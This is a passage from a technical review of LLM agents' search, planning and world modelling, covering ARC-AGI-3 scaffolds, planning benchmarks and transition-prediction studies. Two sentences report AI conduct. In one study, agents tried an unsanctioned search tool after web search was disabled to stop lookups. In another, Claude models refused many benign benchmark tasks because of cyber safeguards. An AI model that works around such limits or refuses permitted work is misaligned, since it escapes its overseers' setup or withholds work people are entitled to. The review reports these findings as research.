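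Newer models solve more games, but a good guess can solve a game without a complete search. Problems without a solution are a harder test. The small reasoning model that Peng and colleagues tested failed to recognize most of them as unsolvable. TSLM, whose training trees included all the failed branches, correctly ended without a solution in 97 of 100 unsolvable games. A search that skipped most branches would also end without a solution, but TSLM solved all 100 of its solvable games too, so its searches were probably thorough.

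That is still not a guarantee. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of skipping or miscalculating each of the 3,888 possible sequences, it would check all of them correctly in only about 2% of games.

Lin and colleagues' method, SEAL-C, gets the guarantee from a program instead. The model suggests promising next steps, and the program explores these first. If they all fail, the program tries every remaining legal step. SEAL-C solved every test game with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A related version without the guarantee solved 99% or 100% of the games while exploring an average of 40 to 85 states, so the model's suggestions eliminated most of the search.

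When the rules are unknown, a model also has to choose its experiments well. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players discover new elements by combining those they have. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance but did worse than OpenAI's o1. It tried more new combinations that failed than people or o1 did, but no more that succeeded.

### Control of the search and knowledge of the environment

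Training can move two separate things into the model's weights. One is control of the search, which means deciding what to try, when to go back and when to stop. The other is knowledge of the transitions, which means knowing what state each action leads to.

| Method | What controls the search | Where knowledge of the transitions comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | Weights, trained on searches by programs | Training texts that give the result of each operation |
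| Schultz et al., external search | Program | Training on billions of game positions |
| Schultz et al., internal search | Weights, with depth and breadth set in the prompt | The same game positions, plus written searches |
| TSLM | Weights mark the branches, program follows them | Training trees, plus rules in the prompt for the grids |
| ToTRL | Weights | Pretraining, rules in the prompt, and puzzle training |
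| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Weights | Mostly pretraining |

Gandhi and colleagues say their model learned an internal world model. This is fair for Countdown, because the model computes the result of every operation itself. But the rules it learned are those of arithmetic, which are the same in every game, and its training texts contained millions of worked operations. The result shows that a model can learn a fixed set of rules and a way of searching at the same time, but not that learning to search helps a model work out new rules.

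In the board-game study, the program could control a search in Hex as well as in chess, but the model's weights didn't contain reliable transitions for Hex. The model had not trained enough on tracking Hex positions, so the team had to use a game engine for the legal moves and new positions. With the engine, the same search procedure raised the model's strength from 713 without search to 1048 with 500 simulations, on the study's internal scale for Hex.

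On the crowded Blocksworld table, a model trained on searches with the ordinary rules might likewise backtrack perfectly and still put block C where there is no room for it. Backtracking would help only if the model received an error message. Planning benchmarks that rename or change the rules test for this weakness, and training on records of an environment's transitions is one way to correct it.

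## The argument that these methods learn nothing about their environments

When a scaffold raises a model's score in an environment, it is tempting to conclude that the model has learned how the environment works. Sceptics doubt this, and their objections combine into one argument:

1. The model's weights stay fixed while the method runs, so the method cannot store anything in them.
2. The transitions come from a program, from the environment itself, or from what pretraining left in the weights. The model does not have to work out the dynamics in any of these cases.
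3. The method discards its context, its tree and its scores when the attempt ends.
4. Higher scores therefore show that the scaffold makes better use of knowledge the model already had, and not that the model learned the environment's dynamics.

Different researchers defend different parts of this argument. The best-known sceptics are Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, whose study of ReAct concluded that models adapt similar examples from the prompt instead of reasoning about the task. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) cites the group's work to explain that models fail at Blocksworld because a valid plan requires "maintaining a consistent world-state" over many steps. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, found that language models "struggle to simulate the complex dynamics of classic planning domains", so they had an ordinary planning tool supply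 the states and legal actions. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, note that in methods such as RAP "the planning is performed by an external algorithm". Li and colleagues write in their survey of world models that many agents "remain largely reactive", meaning that they map each observation to an action without an explicit model of the environment.

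These claims are mostly about what the models lack. Whether a model can learn the rules of an environment while acting in it is a separate question, and the design of the four main methods isn't enough to answer it.

| Method | What proposes actions | What supplies transitions | What scores results | What persists after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Language model | The environment | Nothing during the run | Nothing |
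| Tree of Thoughts | Language model | Language model, program or appended text, depending on the task | Language model | Nothing |
| RAP | Language model, or a program that lists legal actions in Blocksworld | Language model, with a program keeping track of the blocks | Language model, plus a program's goal count in Blocksworld | Nothing |
| LATS | Language model | The environment | Language model, plus a reward at the end of each attempt | Nothing |

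The last column supports the sceptics, but LATS keeps its written reflections across its many attempts at the same question and discards them only when it moves to a new question.

The conclusion still doesn't follow from the premises. A person who cannot form long-term memories could work out the rules of a new game while playing it and forget them afterwards. The argument also has to assume that the model learns nothing from its observations during the attempt. That assumption is safe for Tree of Thoughts and RAP, which receive no observations from an outside environment, but it has to be tested for ReAct and LATS.

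The conclusion also leaves out a third source of higher scores, oracle feedback. On HotpotQA, LATS could keep submitting answers until one was right, which neither teaches the model anything nor makes better use of what it knows.

### Frozen weights

The premise that the model's weights don't change is true of all four methods as researchers usually run them. The main exception is the ReAct experiment that fine-tuned PaLM on 3,000 successful runs.

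But weights that stay fixed during a test may have changed a lot shortly before it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, but one of his submissions used weights that he had trained by reinforcement learning. The same software had recorded how earlier agents behaved, for use in such training. This training could teach a model how to investigate a new game without teaching it the rules of any test game.

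If learning means changing the weights, the sceptics are right by definition. But a newly discovered rule can help a model whether the rule is in the weights or in the prompt. The more useful question is whether the model gets information about the dynamics from the environment and uses it correctly.

### Planning with disguised words

To find out how much a model relies on pretraining, researchers can disguise a familiar problem. PlanBench, a set of planning tests, includes a version of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of all actions and conditions with uninformative ones. "Unstack C from A" might become "a2 C A". The states, legal moves and shortest plans stay the same. This doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, but a model that relies on having read about stacks of blocks should do worse.

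In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's terms. The language model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the ordinary names and 40.0% when every name was new. It never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from actions in the wrong format and actions the rules did not allow. Since the problems were equally hard in both versions, the familiar words must have accounted for the 27.5-point difference.

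Disguising the names in a planning task affects some models more than others. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested several generations of OpenAI's models on planning tasks from a 2023 competition, with both ordinary and disguised names.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |

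GPT-4.1 fits the sceptics' argument, because it solved nothing once the familiar words were gone. GPT-5 kept about three quarters of its successes, and the study suggests that the improvement came from training on problems that require reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost only a little on the disguised tasks, but it wrote much more reasoning for them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Apparently, a model can partly make up for unfamiliar words by working through the rules at length.

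The early finding that language models cannot plan is out of date. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong classical planner, on standard benchmarks, and solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks.

A scaffold adds little for some of these models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models with and without a scaffold built around PDDL on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. The scaffold raised GPT-5 mini from 76.6% to 91.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.7% to 89.7%. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the scaffold, which brought it to 100% on three of the four sets. The scaffold's benefit doesn't follow a simple trend from weaker to stronger models, so it has to be measured for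 each model.

Games can be disguised in the same way. Rada and Lisý turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers fit into a grid (2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom) in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number and raised the winning total to 30.

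Against a perfect opponent, most of the six smaller models played the harder version about as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe, or better. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose a best move 95.6% of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 99.1% of the time in the harder version, although only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries mentioned tic-tac-toe. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS dropped from 90.1% to 77.9%. The models had to apply rules from the prompt, and most could.

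A model can know the rules of a game and still play badly. In the same study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 each played ten games of Connect Four against a program that used Monte Carlo tree search. They lost all thirty, making about ten moves per game on average. They had beaten a random opponent every time, so they could follow the rules, but they did not look far enough ahead. A score alone therefore doesn't prove whether a model has learned the dynamics.

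These tests all state the rules in the prompt, so they show that a model can use rules it has just read, but not that it can discover them.

### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests discovery directly, using a set of small video games from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks of general reasoning. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told the rules, the goal or what the shapes represent. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number needed by people new to the game, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so models cannot memorize them.

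Pretraining may still help with general ideas, such as that a moving shape is probably an object. But it can't supply the rules of a hidden game, so an agent that does well must have learned them while playing.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score that ARC Prize had verified on its hidden games was 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. OpenAI then found that the harness, or scaffold, caused much of the poor performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two settings. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the agent can continue. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

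ARC Prize now tests models both ways. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" also keeps the model's reasoning between calls and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer scores.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Reasoning kept between calls (%) |
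|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness. This figure is so far above the standard score that the model probably ran with its reasoning kept.

The adapter only preserves what the model has already worked out and contains no information about any game. Keeping this reasoning raised the scores of the first three models by 30 to 48 points. It also cut the cost of running GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting from about \$26,000 with the standard harness to \$17,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

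This is strong evidence against the assumption that a frozen model learns nothing during an attempt. An agent could finish a game by blind trial and error, but that would take many actions, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also found that the model wrote down the rules of a game in a compact shorthand as it played. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the orientation of a hub. The notes then list the lengths of the game's mechanisms and the controls that operate them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed this as a symbolic world model, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

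Purpose-built scaffolds had reached similar scores with weaker models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this scaffold, compared with 13.33% in the official test. Part of the difference arises because the team reran games that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

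ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other scaffolds that score 99% to 100% on the public games, at costs from \$400 to almost \$3,000. One of them, Retrodict, does not let the agent take more actions until its guess about the rules accounts for the recorded history.

These scaffolds complicate the premise about where transitions come from. A program supplies the transitions, but the model wrote the game's rules into that program after observing the game. The program therefore contains knowledge that neither the weights nor the developers had beforehand.

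Developers can adjust a scaffold until it works on the public games. Results were lower in the 2026 Kaggle competition, where the agents ran without internet access and on limited hardware. Frieder's best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran an open Qwen model on one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses with short series of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files so that it could still read them after its context filled up and restarted.

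### The same model with four scaffolds

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) bears on how much of such a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. In September and October 2026, Rodionov ran two OpenAI models with four versions of an agent. Each version used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could write files and run programs.

- The baseline agent received a general description of the environment and an instruction to continue until the task was complete.
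- The "stop-and-report" agent received a different instruction. If it became unsure, it was to stop and describe the problem. A script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, but gave no advice about the game.
- A third agent was the same, except that a script, instead of the model, restarted a level after the agent lost.
- The last agent was designed for ARC-AGI-3. It sorted observations by level and attempt, and it had to keep a written model of the game.

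Rodionov used the baseline and stop-and-report agents unchanged in very different environments. None of the four agents received the rules of any game. The table shows the average score on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Model and reasoning setting | Baseline (%) | Stop-and-report (%) | With scripted restarts (%) | Designed for ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
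| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

The model and its reasoning setting mattered more than the choice among these scaffolds. The baseline agent scored 62 points higher at the strongest setting than at the weakest, while the specialized scaffold added at most 26 points at any one setting and 8 at the strongest. But even the baseline agent is a scaffold, with a workspace, a shell and a conversation that continues throughout the game. It reached 89.59% on the public games with the model that had scored 13.33% in the official test.

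The scripted restarts are the most informative comparison. The description already included the instruction to restart after losing, so the script added no knowledge. It still closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialized one, evidently because the agent did not reliably follow the instruction without the script.

This supports part of the sceptics' conclusion, because the scaffolds helped the models use information they already had. But some of that information came from playing the game. The better agents also used more computation. With GPT-5.5 at the lower setting, the specialized agent cost almost seven times as much as the baseline, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better organization from that of extra reasoning.

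On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the stop-and-report instruction changed scores by −1.50 to +2.25 points, so an instruction that helps with unfamiliar games may make little difference elsewhere.

### Experience from earlier attempts

As the argument assumes, the four methods in the table keep nothing from one attempt to the next, but Reflexion showed that adding a written memory is easy. Rada and Lisý found that memories of this kind, designed for question answering and tool use, hardly worked for board games. A game ends with a single win or loss, which doesn't show which move was the mistake.

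Their own system, REAPER, has the model review and comment on every move after the game. It periodically condenses these comments into a few general rules for later games. The model's weights don't change. Without REAPER, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, missed the best move in tic-tac-toe about 12% of the time against a perfect opponent. REAPER substantially improved its play and did better than a memory that only stored past cases. But the rules it collected were about strategy. The model already knew which moves tic-tac-toe allows, so this is evidence of learning to play better but not of learning new dynamics.

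Exploring before starting on a task is closer to learning the environment's dynamics. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, argue that agents in unfamiliar environments commit too early to plans based on their training. In their method, Explore-then-Act, the agent first explores the environment for a fixed number of steps without a task. It then writes a summary of what it found, such as where things are, what each action requires and which actions fail. The program adds this summary to the prompt when the task begins.

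To measure how well an agent explores, Ye and colleagues list facts about each environment that a competent explorer should discover, such as locations, important objects and the conditions for an action. The score is the share of this list that the agent finds:

$$\text{ECC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[c_i \text{ found}]$$

Here $M$ is the number of facts and $c_i$ is one of them. An agent that discovers 8 of 20 facts scores 0.4. On the crowded Blocksworld table, the two-stack limit would be one of the facts, and the agent could find it only by trying to start a third stack.

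Ye and colleagues gave agents up to 100 steps in each of three text environments, including ALFWorld. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped exploring early or kept returning to the same few places. The team then alternated two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that rewarded completed tasks and one that rewarded a high exploration score. The resulting agents explored more widely and completed more tasks afterwards. To check that the explorers' summaries were useful, the team gave summaries from different explorers to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared how often it succeeded.

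The ReAct agent that found the knife in ALFWorld needed 16 commands for the whole task, so 100 steps of exploration would make sense only if the agent had several tasks in the same house or would probably fail otherwise. Exploration is also dangerous where actions cannot be undone, as in the example of the agent that emails a client.

More experience doesn't always help either. Rodionov tested this with AGI Maze, a set of text labyrinths that contain keys, rivers and pits. The agent receives the rules but not the map. In one version of the test, it first played seven tutorial labyrinths with the full map visible, and it kept its conversation and files for the real one. The score for a solved labyrinth depends on the number of actions $a$ and the labyrinth's reference limit $m$:

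$$s=100\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{0.7m}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

If the limit is 100 actions, an agent that needs 70 or fewer scores 100, one that needs 100 scores 49, and one that needs 140 scores 25. The table shows the baseline agent's average over 106 labyrinths.

| Model and reasoning setting | Without tutorials | After seven tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.89 | 46.72 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.32 | 58.35 |
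| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 60.35 | 62.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 69.35 | 68.03 |

The tutorials lowered the score in three of the four cases and more than tripled the cost for GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting. The study doesn't establish why. The old maps may have distracted the model, or playing with a visible map may have encouraged habits that fail when the map is hidden. Either way, storing experience doesn't ensure that the model will use it well.

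### Scores that belong to a model and its scaffold

The same model can score 13% or 95% on the same games depending on its scaffold, so a benchmark score describes the model and its scaffold together. TNW points out that many news reports on the release of GPT-6 Astra, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over Sol but a smaller one than those reports suggested.

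A useful test therefore changes one part at a time. Running several models with one scaffold shows what the model contributes, and running one model with several scaffolds shows what the scaffold contributes, as in Rodionov's table. The test should also record how much computation each run uses, since a scaffold may help only by using more of it.

Agents might also look up information about a game, so Rodionov gave each game a random name and turned off Codex's web search. A second search tool was still available, and agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. He excluded every set of results that contained one of those runs.

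Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that even a carefully measured final score leaves out too much, because two agents can solve the same number of tasks but fail the others for different reasons. They propose to examine the whole run and deliberately change parts of it. A tester might insert a fact that contradicts a later observation, to see whether the agent notices, or return different kinds of error, to see whether it changes its plan or repeats the same call. They have not yet run these experiments.

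The crowded Blocksworld table would suit this approach. An agent could solve several problems without being told about the two-stack limit, and then receive a new problem on the same table. The tester would count how often it tries to start a third stack in four conditions:

- **With its notes and earlier observations.** If it makes fewer illegal attempts than an agent new to the table, it has learned something about the dynamics.
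- **With its notes and earlier observations deleted.** If the weights are frozen, the illegal attempts should return.
- **With its notes given to a different model.** If that model also avoids the third stack, the rule is in the notes and doesn't depend on the model that wrote them.
- **With the limit raised to three, without warning.** An agent that never tries a third stack again would have learned a rule that is now out of date, and would have no way to discover the change.

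## How well language models predict what an environment will do

An agent's success rate depends on both its planning and its knowledge of the environment. To measure the knowledge by itself, researchers give a model a state and an action, ask it to predict the next state, and compare the prediction with what the real environment did.

Some tests require the model to predict the whole next state, and others only what changed. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models concludes that predicting whole states suits compact environments such as text games. Predicting only the changes suits web pages, where a description can run to thousands of tokens and a click usually alters only a few elements.

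A search has to look several actions ahead, so it uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. If each prediction is independently right with probability $p$, then $n$ predictions in a row are all right with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors are not independent. A model that lacks the two-stack rule for the crowded Blocksworld table will mispredict every attempt to start a third stack but may get everything else right. Some errors are also harmless because they concern objects the plan never uses. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and researchers also have to test whole chains of predictions.

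### Prompted models

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 small text games from the ByteSized32 collection. Each game illustrates a scientific or everyday idea. In one, turning on a sink fills the cup in it with water. The test treats the sink turning on and the cup filling as separate changes, because the first follows directly from the agent's action and the second happens afterwards without further action. The prompt contained the true current state, the action, the game's rules and one or two example transitions from another game. The table shows how often GPT-4 predicted the full state correctly when given rules written by people.

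| What GPT-4 had to predict | Cases with a change (%) | Cases without a change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| What the environment then does | 38.6 | 73.8 |
| Both in one step | 59.9 | 63.5 |

At 59.9% accuracy per step, a model would get ten predictions in a row right less than 1% of the time. The errors were concentrated in properties, such as temperature, that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge to predict.

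Without the rules in the prompt, GPT-4 predicted 54.1% of the changing cases correctly when it did both parts in one step, so most of its successes came from pretraining, the state description and the examples. The rules mattered more for predicting what the environment does by itself, where accuracy without them was only 24.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the task themselves on five of the games that GPT-4 found hardest. They got 80% right and GPT-4 got 49%, but they had chosen the cases so that GPT-4 would fail about half of them.

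Newer models still have trouble predicting changes that the environment's reply doesn't show. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave seven models the current state, an action and the code that carries out the action. When the action changed the state, GPT-5.4 predicted the reply correctly in 75.7% of cases but the new state in only 22.7%. GLM-5 had a larger gap, with 81.7% and 21.3%. The models ran without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. The gap is a problem for search because the next prediction starts from the predicted state, and a plausible reply can hide errors in that state.

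The broadest recent test, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), used high reasoning settings. It gave 20 models the history of an interaction and one final action, and compared the response they predicted with the result of running that action. The 1,632 tasks cover code, business software, games, math and science, and dialogue. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.13% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 26.35%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

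The Claude scores understate how well the models predict, because safeguards against cyberattacks made several of them refuse many tasks and the benchmark counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks and was right on about 45% of those it answered, although these may have differed in difficulty from the ones it refused.

The models did worst when an action had indirect effects, as when deleting an account also cancels its orders. On average, they succeeded 43.5% of the time when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed something not named in the action. Much of the success on indirect effects came from GPT-6 Astra. On 952 tasks that combined indirect effects with an outcome that depended on an event more than 40 turns back, it solved 33.5%, compared with a median of 2.2% for the other models. Almost all the tasks with indirect effects also have long histories,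 so the results don't show which of the two causes the difficulty.

This is compatible with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. In those games, the model saw the outcome of each action and could correct its idea of the rules before the next one, whereas in *GlobeBench* it had to predict the outcome without seeing it.

RAP avoided most of these difficulties in Blocksworld, where each action affects only one or two blocks and nothing changes on its own afterwards. Its success there is therefore weak evidence that a frozen model could simulate a website or a company's software.

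### With and without correct answers along the way

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) directly measures how much a model depends on seeing the true results. Each test gives the model the code of a small software service and a record of earlier calls to it. One small edit then changes the code or the stored data, and the model must predict the replies to 40 later calls.

In one test, the service limits how often users can make requests, and the edit makes it reject any request with an amount of 1. Three of the 40 calls fail for this reason. The replies to three others change only because the rejected requests are not counted in the totals. The main score counts only the replies that the edit changes, because a program that ignores the edit would get the other 34 right.

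Zhang tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, with three kinds of prompt. The last column shows the score of a simple rule that repeats the latest reply to the same call.

| What the prompt showed of the later calls | Changed replies predicted exactly, four models (%) | Repeating the latest reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent calls with the true replies | 54.3 to 61.7 | 19.3 |
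| Recent calls with the model's own predictions | 24.8 to 33.2 | 2.2 |
| None of them | 23.2 to 29.0 | 3.3 |

The second row is closest to a search over a prompted world model. The models did little better there than in the third row, where they weren't shown the calls in between. Seeing those calls should have helped a lot, so they must have lost most of that benefit by relying on their own wrong replies or by failing to keep track of the stored data. The models got all 40 replies right in at most 1.2% of the tests.

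ReAct and LATS resemble the first row, since each real observation goes into the prompt. RAP resembles the second.

Developers can also avoid feeding a model's predicted states back in as inputs. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) does this by training a model to go from the starting state to the final state through a series of small edits. This model was more accurate over long sequences than a matched model that reused its predictions. When a false fact was planted in the state, the model that reused its predictions kept carrying it forward, while its effect faded in the other model.

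### A search over a prompted world model

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a search that relies on a language model's predictions. In the simulated task, a robot arm had to move blocks on a table close to each other. The language model predicted the result of each action from a text description and four worked examples. The search ran four simulations of up to ten steps with random actions, and the simulator supplied the true reward.

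The paper compares a full world model, which predicts the result of any action, with a partial one. For the partial model, a language model first lists the actions possible in the current state (called "affordances" in the paper), and the search considers only those. The table shows averages over four runs with three blocks.

| World model | Search score | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish the task |
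|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 40 | Not finished in 10 |
| Partial, actions listed by a language model | 3.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial, actions listed by a program | 5.0 | 15.75 | 2 |

With the full model, the search never reached a state with a reward, but with the partial model it succeeded using about the same number of calls. A language model predicted the results in both cases, but the search considered different actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure came from wrong predictions and how much from wasting a very small budget on impossible actions.

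People also helped the partial model by including rules in its prompt, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The last row shows that a program did this job much better than the language model. RAP also used a program for it.

Shortening the list of actions greatly reduces the search. If a task needs one particular sequence of $L$ actions and the search picks each action at random from $n$, it needs $n^L$ attempts on average. For three steps, that is 1,728 attempts with twelve actions and 27 with three. But if the short list leaves out a necessary action, the search can never succeed. Even when the team replaced the language model's predictions with the exact simulator, the search still failed badly under a fixed budget if the list of possible actions was wrong.

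The advantage was less clear on harder problems. With seven blocks, the policy from the partial model earned an average reward of 0.21 in the test environment, and the policy from the full model earned −0.84. The partial model's result varied by about 0.6 between runs, so it is not clearly above zero.

### Models fine-tuned on recorded transitions

Training on records of an environment improves prediction far more than prompting does. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded GPT-4o acting in several text environments. They collected 40,000 runs each for ALFWorld, SciWorld (a game of simple science experiments) and TextWorld (a generator of text adventures), and 70,000 for WebShop. They used these records to fine-tune two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to predict the environment's next response.

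The table shows how often a prediction exactly matched the environment's true response. The last column instead covers whole episodes. An agent first played in the fine-tuned model instead of the real environment, and the team then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The column gives the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it played in the real environment from the start.

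| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned (%) | Ratio for whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |

The comparison overstates the difference in knowledge between the prompted and the fine-tuned models, because exact matching tests phrasing as well as knowledge. In TextWorld, for instance, several descriptions can fit the same state. A model can learn the expected phrasing from examples or from training without learning anything about the environment. GPT-5 scored only 35% on ALFWorld without examples, less than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, but 67% with three examples.

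The near-perfect scores also depend on the model's starting information. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the fine-tuned model received a full description of the initial state, including details an agent would have to discover, such as which countertop the knife was on. It only had to predict what each action does, and it learned this almost completely.

Plans made inside the fine-tuned model usually worked when replayed in the actual environment, at least for the first three. In TextWorld, replays could succeed even when many predictions didn't match exactly, but it was a lenient test because nearly every agent solved all its tasks there.

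WebShop was the exception because its search results vary so much. The model had to invent the products a search would return, and these differed from the real shop's. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned how the shop works, but not its full range of products.

How much training a model needs to predict an environment depends on how regular the environment is. In the three rule-governed games, accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded runs, and a model with 1.5 billion weights was enough. On WebShop, accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 runs. On StableToolBench, a large collection of software tools, it was still rising at 160,000 examples and reached only 49%.

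In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model also worked in homes with new layouts and new types of room, so it had learned what actions do and hadn't just memorized floor plans. But doors and fridges follow the same rules in all the homes, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work if the rules changed.

The records also have to include unusual behaviour. All of them came from GPT-4o, and predictions were less reliable for weaker agents, whose odd choices led to situations that GPT-4o rarely reached. In one SciWorld experiment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when all the training runs came from GPT-4o and 0.81 when they came from four different models. This matters for search, which by design tries actions that a good agent would avoid.

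Reinforcement learning can produce similar gains. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) raised next-state accuracy from 16.8% to 76.2% on 512 new ALFWorld cases, and from 18.9% to 73.8% on τ²-Bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer. Its model learned to describe the next state in general terms, without details such as the number in "fridge 1", so these figures can't be compared with exact-match scores. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the ByteSized32 transitions and rewarded only correct predictions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved accuracy by 34.7% on transitions where the state stayed the same and by 8.9% on those where it changed.

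Training on many environments doesn't yet produce a reliable simulator for new ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to predict observations in seven domains, including command lines, websites and phone apps. On *GlobeBench*, the model scored 14.46% and ranked 15th of 20, below most general-purpose models.

A frozen model can predict transitions very well for a search if it has already been trained on records of that environment or one with the same rules. Pretraining alone gives much weaker results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that ordinary language pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or long interactions.

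### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The tests so far ask a model for its predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start instead from what an agent can do. They prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model encoded in its choices, whatever its design or training. The proof makes these assumptions:

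- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
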